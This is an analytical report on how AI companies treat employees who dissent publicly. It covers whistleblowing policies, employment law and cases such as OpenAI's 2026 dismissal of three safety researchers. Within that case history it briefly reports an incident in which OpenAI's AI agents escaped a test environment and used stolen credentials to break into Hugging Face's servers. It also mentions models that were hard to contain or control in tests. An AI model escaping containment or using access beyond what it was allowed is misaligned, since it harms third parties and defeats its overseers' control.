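If an OpenAI researcher posts that the next model is reckless but gives no confidential details, the company's policy neither lists the post as misconduct nor clearly protects it. The policy does list "media leaks" and other unauthorised disclosures as misconduct. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith", and the researcher could argue that posting counts as raising a concern. But OpenAI also expects staff to use the channels it describes, which lead to managers, company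 departments, the hotline and government authorities, not to journalists, outside safety evaluators or social media. What happens to the researcher would therefore depend on the employee handbook, which OpenAI has not published, and on management's discretion.

Only the appendix for the European Union mentions disclosure to the media or civil society groups. OpenAI explains there that the law may protect public disclosure if an employee has reported the matter without getting appropriate action in time, reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or reasonably fears that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Outside these limited circumstances, OpenAI writes, "public disclosure may not be protected."

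OpenAI's summary of the first circumstance looks too generous. It covers people who have reported a concern "internally and/or to a competent authority", but the EU directive behind the appendix requires a report to an authority, whether or not the person reported internally first. Unless national law is more lenient, the directive might not protect an employee who complained only to OpenAI, waited and then called a newspaper.

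The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, had criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy and discussed its findings with the company, which said it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy any leading AI company had published. AIWI praised the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30.

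AIWI also found serious gaps. OpenAI had not described how an employee could appeal against an outcome, or shown how independent the compliance team was of executives. Its promise not to identify people who file reports unless they consent appears only in the EU appendix. OpenAI also had not made clear whether an employee could enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond what the law already guarantees. That last gap matters most to anyone relying on the policy, because breaking an unenforceable promise costs the company some reputation but may leave the employee without a job.

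To show the danger of internal reporting, AIWI cites research that found internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people complain internally before they go anywhere else, so the figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than the alternatives. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is sound either way. After OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, AIWI's co-leader, Koch (2026), argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the danger of self-policing.

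AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, lists OpenAI as the only one of six to have done so. None of the six has published figures on how its whistleblowing system performs. Anthropic has since released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed and surveyed did not know or understand their employer's procedures, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. These remarks are anonymous and were collected by a group that campaigns on the issue, but they fit the older evidence from government, where employees doubted that official channels would help them.

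### What companies told the surveyors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sent them a questionnaire about whistleblowing in 2025. The institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly protects staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups, when internal channels fail. It also asked whether any agreement contains non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. The table shows the answers from the winter edition.

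| Company | Does the policy protect disclosure to outsiders? | Do agreements contain clauses that could deter disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, broadly | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, broadly | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure |
| OpenAI | Yes, broadly | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure |
| xAI | Only reports to a competent regulator | No answer |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | Declined to answer |

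The Future of Life Institute published only three answers to the question about clauses, although four companies completed this part of the survey. The layout suggests that the "No" is Anthropic's and the blank is that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the summer edition, the institute had recorded a "No" from xAI.

The answers about outsiders are less reassuring than they first appear. OpenAI chose the broadest option but added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. Such agencies are only one of the three kinds of outsider in the question, and OpenAI's published policy gives no general protection to someone who talks to a journalist. Google DeepMind chose the same option, but the internal policies it relied on are not public, so the public cannot check the claim. Anthropic's "No" is hard to take literally, because the question included confidentiality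 clauses and AI companies guard their technical secrets closely. Anthropic may have read the question as being only about non-disparagement, or its confidentiality terms may have an exception for safety concerns.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both acknowledged clauses that limit public disclosure. OpenAI said its clauses covered confidentiality and that it used non-disparagement only in specific mutual agreements. Google DeepMind gave no explanation, and its non-disparagement clause became public only about a year later. Wilkins reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, staff petitioned managers to remove the clause, which Google had dropped only for new hires. A spokesperson said the company had always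 encouraged "open dialogue about safety and responsibility". If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it from the old contracts.

Meta did use a non-disparagement agreement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent undermined it. The best-known case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a memoir critical of the company in 2025. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book. She was not an AI researcher, but one at Meta with a similar agreement would have reason to take that agreement seriously.

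### Permission, edits and other unwritten rules

Few companies publish a speaking policy. Under Google's public code of conduct, employees must not disclose confidential information in posts or to the press, or give the impression that they speak for Google without authorisation. They should check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement on the company's behalf. The code does not specify what happens to an employee who follows these rules and criticises a Google product.

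In an online discussion in 2025, Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, described the unwritten rules he thinks large companies generally follow, though he was unsure about some of this. In his view, a company lets employees give podcast interviews or talk to journalists on the record partly because it trusts them not to provide material for a damaging headline. They may hold alarming opinions if they express them carefully when speaking in that role. Technical language can help, because a term like "self-exfiltration" makes a less striking headline than its rough meaning, that a model escapes from the data centre.

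Nanda wrote that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it appears. Hosts usually agree, because those who annoy the company may not get to interview its other researchers. Listeners can't tell what the company removed or what the guest avoided saying. Nanda thought viewers of one of his recent interviews might draw some wrong conclusions if they assumed he was speaking his mind fully.

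According to Nanda, a researcher who embarrasses the company on a podcast will probably keep their job, but the company is likely to stop giving them permission for interviews. The researcher could be fired if they then go on prominent programmes against instructions and keep expressing inflammatory opinions. Nanda considered giving interviews without permission a much bigger offence than writing a provocative post, even one that spreads widely, and thought a remark on an obscure blog might go unnoticed.

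Nanda considered this reasonable for a company. Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, objected that researchers who accept such terms help to mislead the public. They disagreed more about the ethics of the arrangement than about how it works. Nanda's account deserves some weight because he has dealt with the process himself and was defending it. But it comes from one person at one company, and no written rule has come out to confirm it.

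Losing media access is a mild penalty for a researcher, but it affects what the public hears. If a company lets careful speakers keep giving interviews and stops blunt ones, the researchers journalists can reach will sound less worried than their colleagues, even if nobody is fired.

Employees of other companies spoke more bluntly in the same discussion. One from OpenAI repeated an opinion they had often expressed in public, that racing towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing people seems really bad. A colleague who opposed a ban or pause on AI development supported that person's freedom to express this opinion. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be better. This person often voiced such views inside Anthropic without much social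 penalty, but did not expect the same at other companies.

These comments show that some staff at both companies could condemn the race in public. They are poor evidence of how safe the average employee feels, because they leave out anyone who was afraid to comment. All of the speakers were also criticising the industry or the world's approach to AI. An employee can say that everyone should stop without accusing their own managers of anything, and a company whose leaders warn about the same dangers can hardly treat that as disloyalty. Criticism of a particular launch would be a harder test of what the companies tolerate.

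Rules about internal speech also affect public speech, because open letters usually begin with conversations among colleagues. In early 2026, Turner posted a message in a Google DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. It got more than 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising directly through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The petition was meant to stay internal, but the *New York Times* later reported on it.

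To its credit, Google left the message up long enough for all this to happen. Dean also publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. But that brief criticised the government, whereas Turner's campaign against Google's own deal stayed mostly internal until he had left the company.

### What the law adds

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI points out that US technology companies usually confirm this in their contracts, and such a clause can override promises in an internal policy. Any protection for expressing an opinion therefore has to come from a specific statute.

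California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to stop certain employees from reporting dangers or to punish them for it. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem.

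An opinion alone does not meet these conditions, and SB 53 does not protect statements to the public. If a model tester sent a warning to the Attorney General and then posted it online, the law would protect only the first disclosure. The state's older whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry, has much the same limit. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company, so Satrajit Chatterjee could use it against Google after complaining to his superiors.

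New York's legislators removed employee protections from the RAISE Act, the state's law on the largest AI developers, before they passed it in 2025. Employees in New York and Illinois can still rely on their state's general whistleblower law, which Illinois strengthened in January 2025. Both laws cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of law, so a researcher could report a dangerous model even if no rule forbade it. But both protect people who go to a supervisor or a public body, and neither covers someone who only publishes an opinion.

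Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it had not passed when AIWI wrote about it in January 2026. It would protect employees who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or substantial dangers from AI to regulators, Congress or their own managers. This would help a great deal where existing federal laws do not apply. AIWI gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law that bans retaliation only against people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bill would not protect a researcher who told a newspaper that the company was moving too fast.

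The EU's whistleblower directive does protect public disclosures, but only in the limited circumstances that OpenAI's appendix summarises. AIWI notes that it covers violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas covered. An employee who only thinks that a lawful release is unwise does not meet this condition, even if the danger seems imminent.

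British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under that law, a contract term cannot prevent a protected disclosure, so the lab could not lawfully use its non-disparagement clause to silence a genuine whistleblower. To be protected, a disclosure has to convey information, and the conditions are stricter for going to the press than for going to a regulator. British law also protects employees from discrimination over their philosophical beliefs, but the test that tribunals use excludes opinions based on the present state of information, as most opinions about a product launch are. After a qualifying period, British employees can also challenge an unfair dismissal, which gives them a general advantage over Americans. The employer must then show that it had an acceptable reason and behaved reasonably. This makes it harder to fire someone over a single post, but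 it does not give employees a right to post.

American labour law comes closer to protecting public argument, if employees act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects joint action over pay and working conditions, whether or not employees have a union. It excludes supervisors, and so probably many senior researchers who run teams. In 1978 the Supreme Court confirmed that employees can use this right to appeal to legislators and the public about matters that affect them as employees. Employees who sign a joint letter asking for protection from retaliation, such as "A Right to Warn", have a good claim under this rule.

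A public letter that attacks a company's product has weaker legal protection than one about working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television station technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it, and the court treated the criticism as disloyalty. Researchers who jointly declared their company's new model unsafe for the public could also be lawfully dismissed, unless they connected the danger to their own working conditions.

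A few states protect opinions more directly. Connecticut lets private employees sue if they are punished for speech that the US Constitution would protect against the government, so long as the speech does not substantially interfere with their work or their relationship with the employer. However, none of the leading AI companies has its headquarters in Connecticut. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or to threaten to fire them to make them follow a political line. The state's Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. A researcher in San Francisco who publicly backs an AI bill that the company opposes has a real legal argument against being fired for it, though the company can answer that it acted for some other reason. A researcher who only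 calls the company's next model reckless would have difficulty arguing that the remark was political activity.

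## What happened to AI researchers who disagreed in public?

The law seldom protects a mere opinion, so what happens to a researcher who disagrees in public depends mostly on management and on how easily the researcher could find another job. Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty connects these two factors. People who could plausibly leave argue more effectively, because an employer who wants to keep them has to listen. But if leaving is too easy, they may go without arguing. Loyalty, by which Hirschman means attachment to the organisation, can keep them there long enough to argue for change.

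Hirschman also noticed that exit is incomplete when an organisation's decisions affect everybody, because people who quit still have to live with those decisions. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic does not escape the danger by moving to a university, and may stay at a company they distrust in the hope of making it slightly safer.

### A bill the companies opposed

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The signatories wrote in a personal capacity and relied on no confidential information. They said the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as making biological weapons easier to obtain. Newsom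 vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

No company is known to have dismissed anyone for signing the letter, but some signatories risked less than others. Former employees had no job to lose, and Anthropic's staff were not contradicting their employer, which had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Only current staff at companies that opposed the bill were testing whether their employer would tolerate public disagreement. Even they were disagreeing about what the state should do, and did not accuse their managers of anything.

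### Two senior critics

A year later, Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI's conduct. He led its mission alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI wanted private messages about SB 53, the California AI law that Encode had supported. The company, which was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

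Achiam responded on X that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He wrote that OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He revealed no secret, because Calvin had already described the subpoena. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in public, and Achiam kept his job.

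In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". This could have been a promotion, a polite way of sidelining him, or an ordinary reorganisation, and no public evidence connects it to the subpoenas. His estimate of the risk of speaking out is more informative. He had a senior title and a job that practically invited him to raise the matter, yet he thought one mild sentence might end his career. Junior colleagues who read that sentence had reason to be more cautious.

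Yann LeCun disagreed with Meta for much longer and seemed much less worried about it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Meta's research lab in 2013. While Meta was spending billions of dollars on large language models, he argued in talks, interviews and posts that they would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he advised students who wanted to achieve it to work on something else. His argument was scientific and drew on published research, so he could make it in full without disclosing anything confidential.

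Meta let LeCun keep saying this for years, and it had good reasons to. His fame attracted researchers, and he agreed with the company on other disputed questions, such as releasing models openly and opposing SB 1047. But in 2025 Meta created a new unit to pursue "superintelligence" with language models and put Alexandr Wang, a much younger entrepreneur, in charge. LeCun began reporting to Wang, and that November he announced that he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach.

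Hirschman described how an organisation can weaken dissent without punishing anyone. He drew on a former official's account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which colleagues gave doubters a recognised role. The doubters could object and everyone felt they had been heard, but their objections lost force because they were predictable. LeCun's position at Meta looks somewhat similar, although his ideas did shape his own lab's work. After leaving, he told the *Financial Times* that Meta's staff had fudged some of the test results for its Llama 4 model. He had not made this claim about the company's internal conduct publicly while he worked there.

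### The Pentagon's demands

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Several hundred people signed, mostly from Google. The organisers verified where signatories worked but let them withhold their names from the public.

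The letter concerned deals that the employers were still negotiating, which makes it a harder test than SB 1047. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was already in the news, so the letter did not involve leaked terms. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and it soon amended the agreement to strengthen the language on surveillance. Staff criticism may have contributed to the change, but so may public anger. Neither company is known to have dismissed anyone for signing.

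Anthropic sued after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, again in a personal capacity. They argued that punishing a company for its safety limits would discourage open discussion of AI's dangers. Jeff Dean, the best-known signatory, was defending a competitor against a government that Google wanted as a customer, so his signature carried some risk for the company. But he was also one of Google's most senior and longest-serving engineers, and Google would have had to justify disciplining him to thousands of people who admired him.

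Alex Turner, who had much less protection, campaigned inside Google DeepMind against Google's deal with the Pentagon. Nothing suggests that Google punished him before he resigned. He objected through an internal message, a petition and private appeals, which were nearly all the options he had inside the company, but none of them changed the decision.

Turner's case fits Hirschman's scheme closely. He had reasons to try persuasion first because he was attached to his colleagues and the lab's work, and the demand for AI researchers made the threat of leaving credible. But Google could lose one researcher without much harm. A few dozen simultaneous resignations might have had a different effect, though the colleagues who reacted to his message with a heart had not agreed to resign.

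### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. The same month, over a thousand employees of top AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

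OpenAI let outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 12, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators more access to the company.

By October 1, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

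An OpenAI spokesperson first said that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company later alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9, it called the matter a "breach of trust". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

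The three had published a letter the day before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and answered the accusations they had heard. They also posted individual accounts:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
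- Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied ever having shared any.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI gave a quite different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The letter adds that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

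All three denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to agree limits across companies. That is a sensible argument about motive but cannot prove that none of them spoke to a reporter. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

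The two accounts differ less on the facts than their tone suggests. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved that work. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that Balesni had shared materials outside the company, but said he had first removed sensitive details and checked with his managers. They described the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as still "being developed in real time", while OpenAI called its policies "clear". Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether any rule covered what Korbak and Balesni did.

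If the rules were unsettled, an abrupt dismissal is hard to justify unless the information was extremely sensitive. A manager could have told Korbak to stop, or to copy in a lawyer. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if it had already warned the three, or if they had disclosed something far more important than they admit. It has not publicly claimed to have warned them. It may have legitimate reasons for keeping quiet, such as protecting their privacy or the information, but keeping quiet would also let it avoid defending a weak decision.

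### What came out later

Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the case involved Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three denied leaking the designs.

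Redwood was one of the organisations OpenAI had allowed in, so contact with its staff was not suspicious in itself. The disappearing messages are harder for the researchers to defend. Many people use that setting out of habit, but when an employee discusses sensitive work in messages that delete themselves, the employer can't check what was shared, and the researchers lose the record that could have cleared them. Unless someone kept copies, the most important evidence in the case may no longer exist.

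OpenAI also had a separate reason to worry about secrecy. It dismissed the researchers after one of its engineers was arrested and, according to Free Press Journal, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that believes it has a spy may treat private conversations with outsiders far more severely than it did a month earlier. This would explain why the dismissals were sudden, even if OpenAI had no hostility to safety research, and it would fit the researchers' complaint that they were dismissed for conduct that used to be normal.

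On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The company had until November 13 to answer, and it does not seem to have published a reply.

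The lawmakers also repeated a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees seem to have raised the kind of concern that OpenAI's published policy invites, and the executives' reply gives colleagues a reason to raise their concerns outside the company.

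In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information in April 2024. It was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies, sent it to board members, and was formally warned for it. He said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

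In both years OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information, and the staff answered that they had removed the sensitive parts before consulting outsiders. This could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality to get rid of critics, or that safety researchers keep underestimating how much a company considers secret. To tell which, we would need to know how OpenAI treats a product engineer who discusses similar material with a friend at another firm, and it has released nothing about that.

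None of the reasons the three say they heard in 2026 concerned a public statement, and OpenAI has not cited the July letter as a cause, so their dismissal is not a clear case of a company punishing public dissent. Their conversations with METR would not normally count as protected disclosures either, because METR is a private nonprofit, not a government authority. The case matters for public dissent mainly because of how colleagues interpret it. Wang thought the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why".

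OpenAI disputes that message. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with what the three had recommended. One recommendation was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI agrees, it could publish such rules, which would reassure its staff more than another statement that they have nothing to fear.

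### Why some people withheld their names

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found some of these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The employees spoke anonymously, although four months earlier hundreds of their colleagues had signed a public letter about slowing down.

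Confidentiality is the simplest explanation for the anonymity. An employee who describes how an unreleased model behaved is probably breaking an agreement, and giving their name would be admitting it. The October dismissals had also made the risk of being fired more vivid. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because employees would have had to keep such test results confidential even if OpenAI had fired nobody.

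Other motives probably played a part. Many employees own shares that would lose value if customers or investors took the warnings seriously. Some probably wanted to influence a debate among colleagues without being the person who embarrassed the company. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, can lead people to object quietly as well as publicly, and an employee who still hopes to influence the company's decisions may not want to be known for denouncing one.

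Anonymity made it easier for the experts to give the warning, but it left readers with less to judge it by. Readers could not tell whether "many" meant 20 people or 500, whether the speakers had run the tests themselves, or whether they had a rival plan to promote. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to answer any particular expert. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Both companies took the concern seriously but did not confirm how widely their employees shared it.

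Outsiders learn even less when researchers leave without saying why. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that he could not speak for all the safety staff who had resigned, but suspected that they shared his belief that the company was not ready for what it was building.

### What do companies tolerate?

The table summarises the cases. "No known punishment" means only that nobody has publicly reported any.

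| Case | What they said, and where | Confidential information? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo; sent a document to outside researchers | OpenAI alleged a leak; he disputed it | OpenAI fired him |
| SB 1047 letter, 2024 | Urged the governor to sign a bill that several employers opposed | No | Newsom vetoed the bill; no known punishment |
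| Achiam, 2025 | Criticised OpenAI's subpoenas on X | No | OpenAI later disbanded his team and gave him a new title |
| LeCun, until 2025 | Rejected Meta's main technical approach in talks and posts | No | He kept his job for years, lost influence and left |
| Pentagon letter, 2026 | Asked Google and OpenAI to refuse military demands | No | Both companies signed deals; no known punishment |
| Court brief, 2026 | Supported Anthropic against the government | No | No known punishment |
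| Turner, 2026 | Campaigned inside Google DeepMind; published his account after leaving | Not in the internal campaign, as far as is known | Google signed the deal and he resigned |
| July letter, 2026 | Called for slower development of advanced AI | No | No known punishment for signing |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Worked with outside evaluators or other companies; published a letter after their dismissal | OpenAI says yes; they deny any leak | OpenAI fired them |
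| Axios report, 2026 | Described fears about unreleased models to a journalist | Probably | Unknown |

The cases fit the idea that companies tolerate opinions on public matters more than disagreement that involves internal information. Staff kept their jobs after arguing about legislation, government demands and the direction of AI research. OpenAI's dismissals all came with an accusation of mishandling information.

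In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and published his conversations with it. Google rejected the claim and fired him, citing its data security rules. LeCun and Lemoine both contradicted their employers about what language models are, but only Lemoine published internal material. LeCun was also far more eminent, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much the disclosure mattered.

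The evidence on pending deals is weaker. Turner and the signatories of the Pentagon letter opposed contracts that their employers wanted, apparently without being punished. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees in connection with sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The protesters opposed an existing deal and did not need secret information to do so. Google said it fired people for disrupting its offices, although some of them denied disrupting anything. The method of protest also matters, because a company may tolerate a petition and still fire people for occupying an executive's office.

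Several other differences could explain the same pattern. Hundreds of people signed the public letters, and a company can't easily fire hundreds of researchers. The two who spoke alone and kept their jobs, Achiam and LeCun, were senior. Some of the tolerated opinions were also close to what executives believed. By September 2026, leaders of some AI companies were themselves calling for ways to slow down, so an employee who had signed the July letter was no longer far from their position.

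The reasons companies give for dismissals can also mislead, even when they are true. Confidentiality rules are so broad that many researchers who talk to colleagues elsewhere probably break them at some point. An employer that wanted to remove a critic could search the critic's messages, find a breach and cite it truthfully. The table would then list the dismissal as a case about information, even if the critic's opinion was the real cause. Neither OpenAI's denial nor the researchers' belief that the stated reasons were pretexts is enough to show whether this happened.

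These cases cannot show how often companies retaliate, because they became public only when someone posted, sued, resigned publicly or talked to a reporter. They leave out people who accepted a settlement and kept quiet, and people whose managers did not mind a critical post that no journalist noticed. Nor can the three dismissals in October be compared with the 394 OpenAI signatures on the July letter to show that fewer than 1 percent of critics lose their jobs. OpenAI did not cite the letter as a reason for firing anyone, other signatories may have lost a promotion or a project without telling the press, and employees who feared the consequences would not have signed.

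## Does research from inside companies reveal what the company would rather not say?

A fired critic can call a reporter, but a paper that a reviewer blocks usually leaves no trace outside the company. Neither does a study that a researcher never began because approval seemed unlikely. Erick Turner calculated what share of unwelcome results about antidepressants was published, but nobody can do the same for AI companies, because outsiders can count only the unwelcome results that the companies publish.

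Researchers look for indirect signs that companies hold back findings. They compare the topics that companies and universities study, the answers the two groups give to the same question, or the later careers of people who reached welcome and unwelcome conclusions. It also helps to examine findings against interest, which are published results that make the publisher's own product, policy or reputation look worse. One such finding shows that the company allowed that result to be published, but not how many others it held back.

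### Which topics companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research topics. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model, working from titles and abstracts, to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

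Counted this way, the companies wrote fewer papers than the universities (1,527 compared with 3,578), but their papers had more citations (about 120,000 compared with about 79,000). In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. A topic these companies neglect is therefore likely to get less attention across the field.

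The companies focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release, and left most work on ethics and bias to universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and known problems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The researchers concluded that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once people use a product, and blamed commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes remote catastrophes.

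The neglect looks less uniform once each topic's count is divided by the group's total output:

| Topic of the keywords | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |
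| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much on model errors as the universities did, which they would be unlikely to do if they mainly avoided embarrassing subjects. They lagged most in medicine and misinformation, but universities have medical schools and social scientists, which could explain much of that gap without any suppression. However, a keyword search does not distinguish papers written to expose a problem from papers written to advertise a solution, and many papers on hallucinations propose ways to reduce them. Several of the counts are also tiny, and the companies' figure for copyright is based on two papers.

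Universities had some of the same gaps as the companies. Neither group produced a paper in the sample on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Strauss and colleagues estimated that only 15 to 35 percent of the papers that tested models dealt substantially with products in use, and the share was about the same for both groups. Universities have no product to protect, so commercial caution can't directly explain the gaps in their research, but a lack of data might. The companies hold the records of how people use chatbots, and by keeping those records private they can limit what universities study as well as what their own staff publish.

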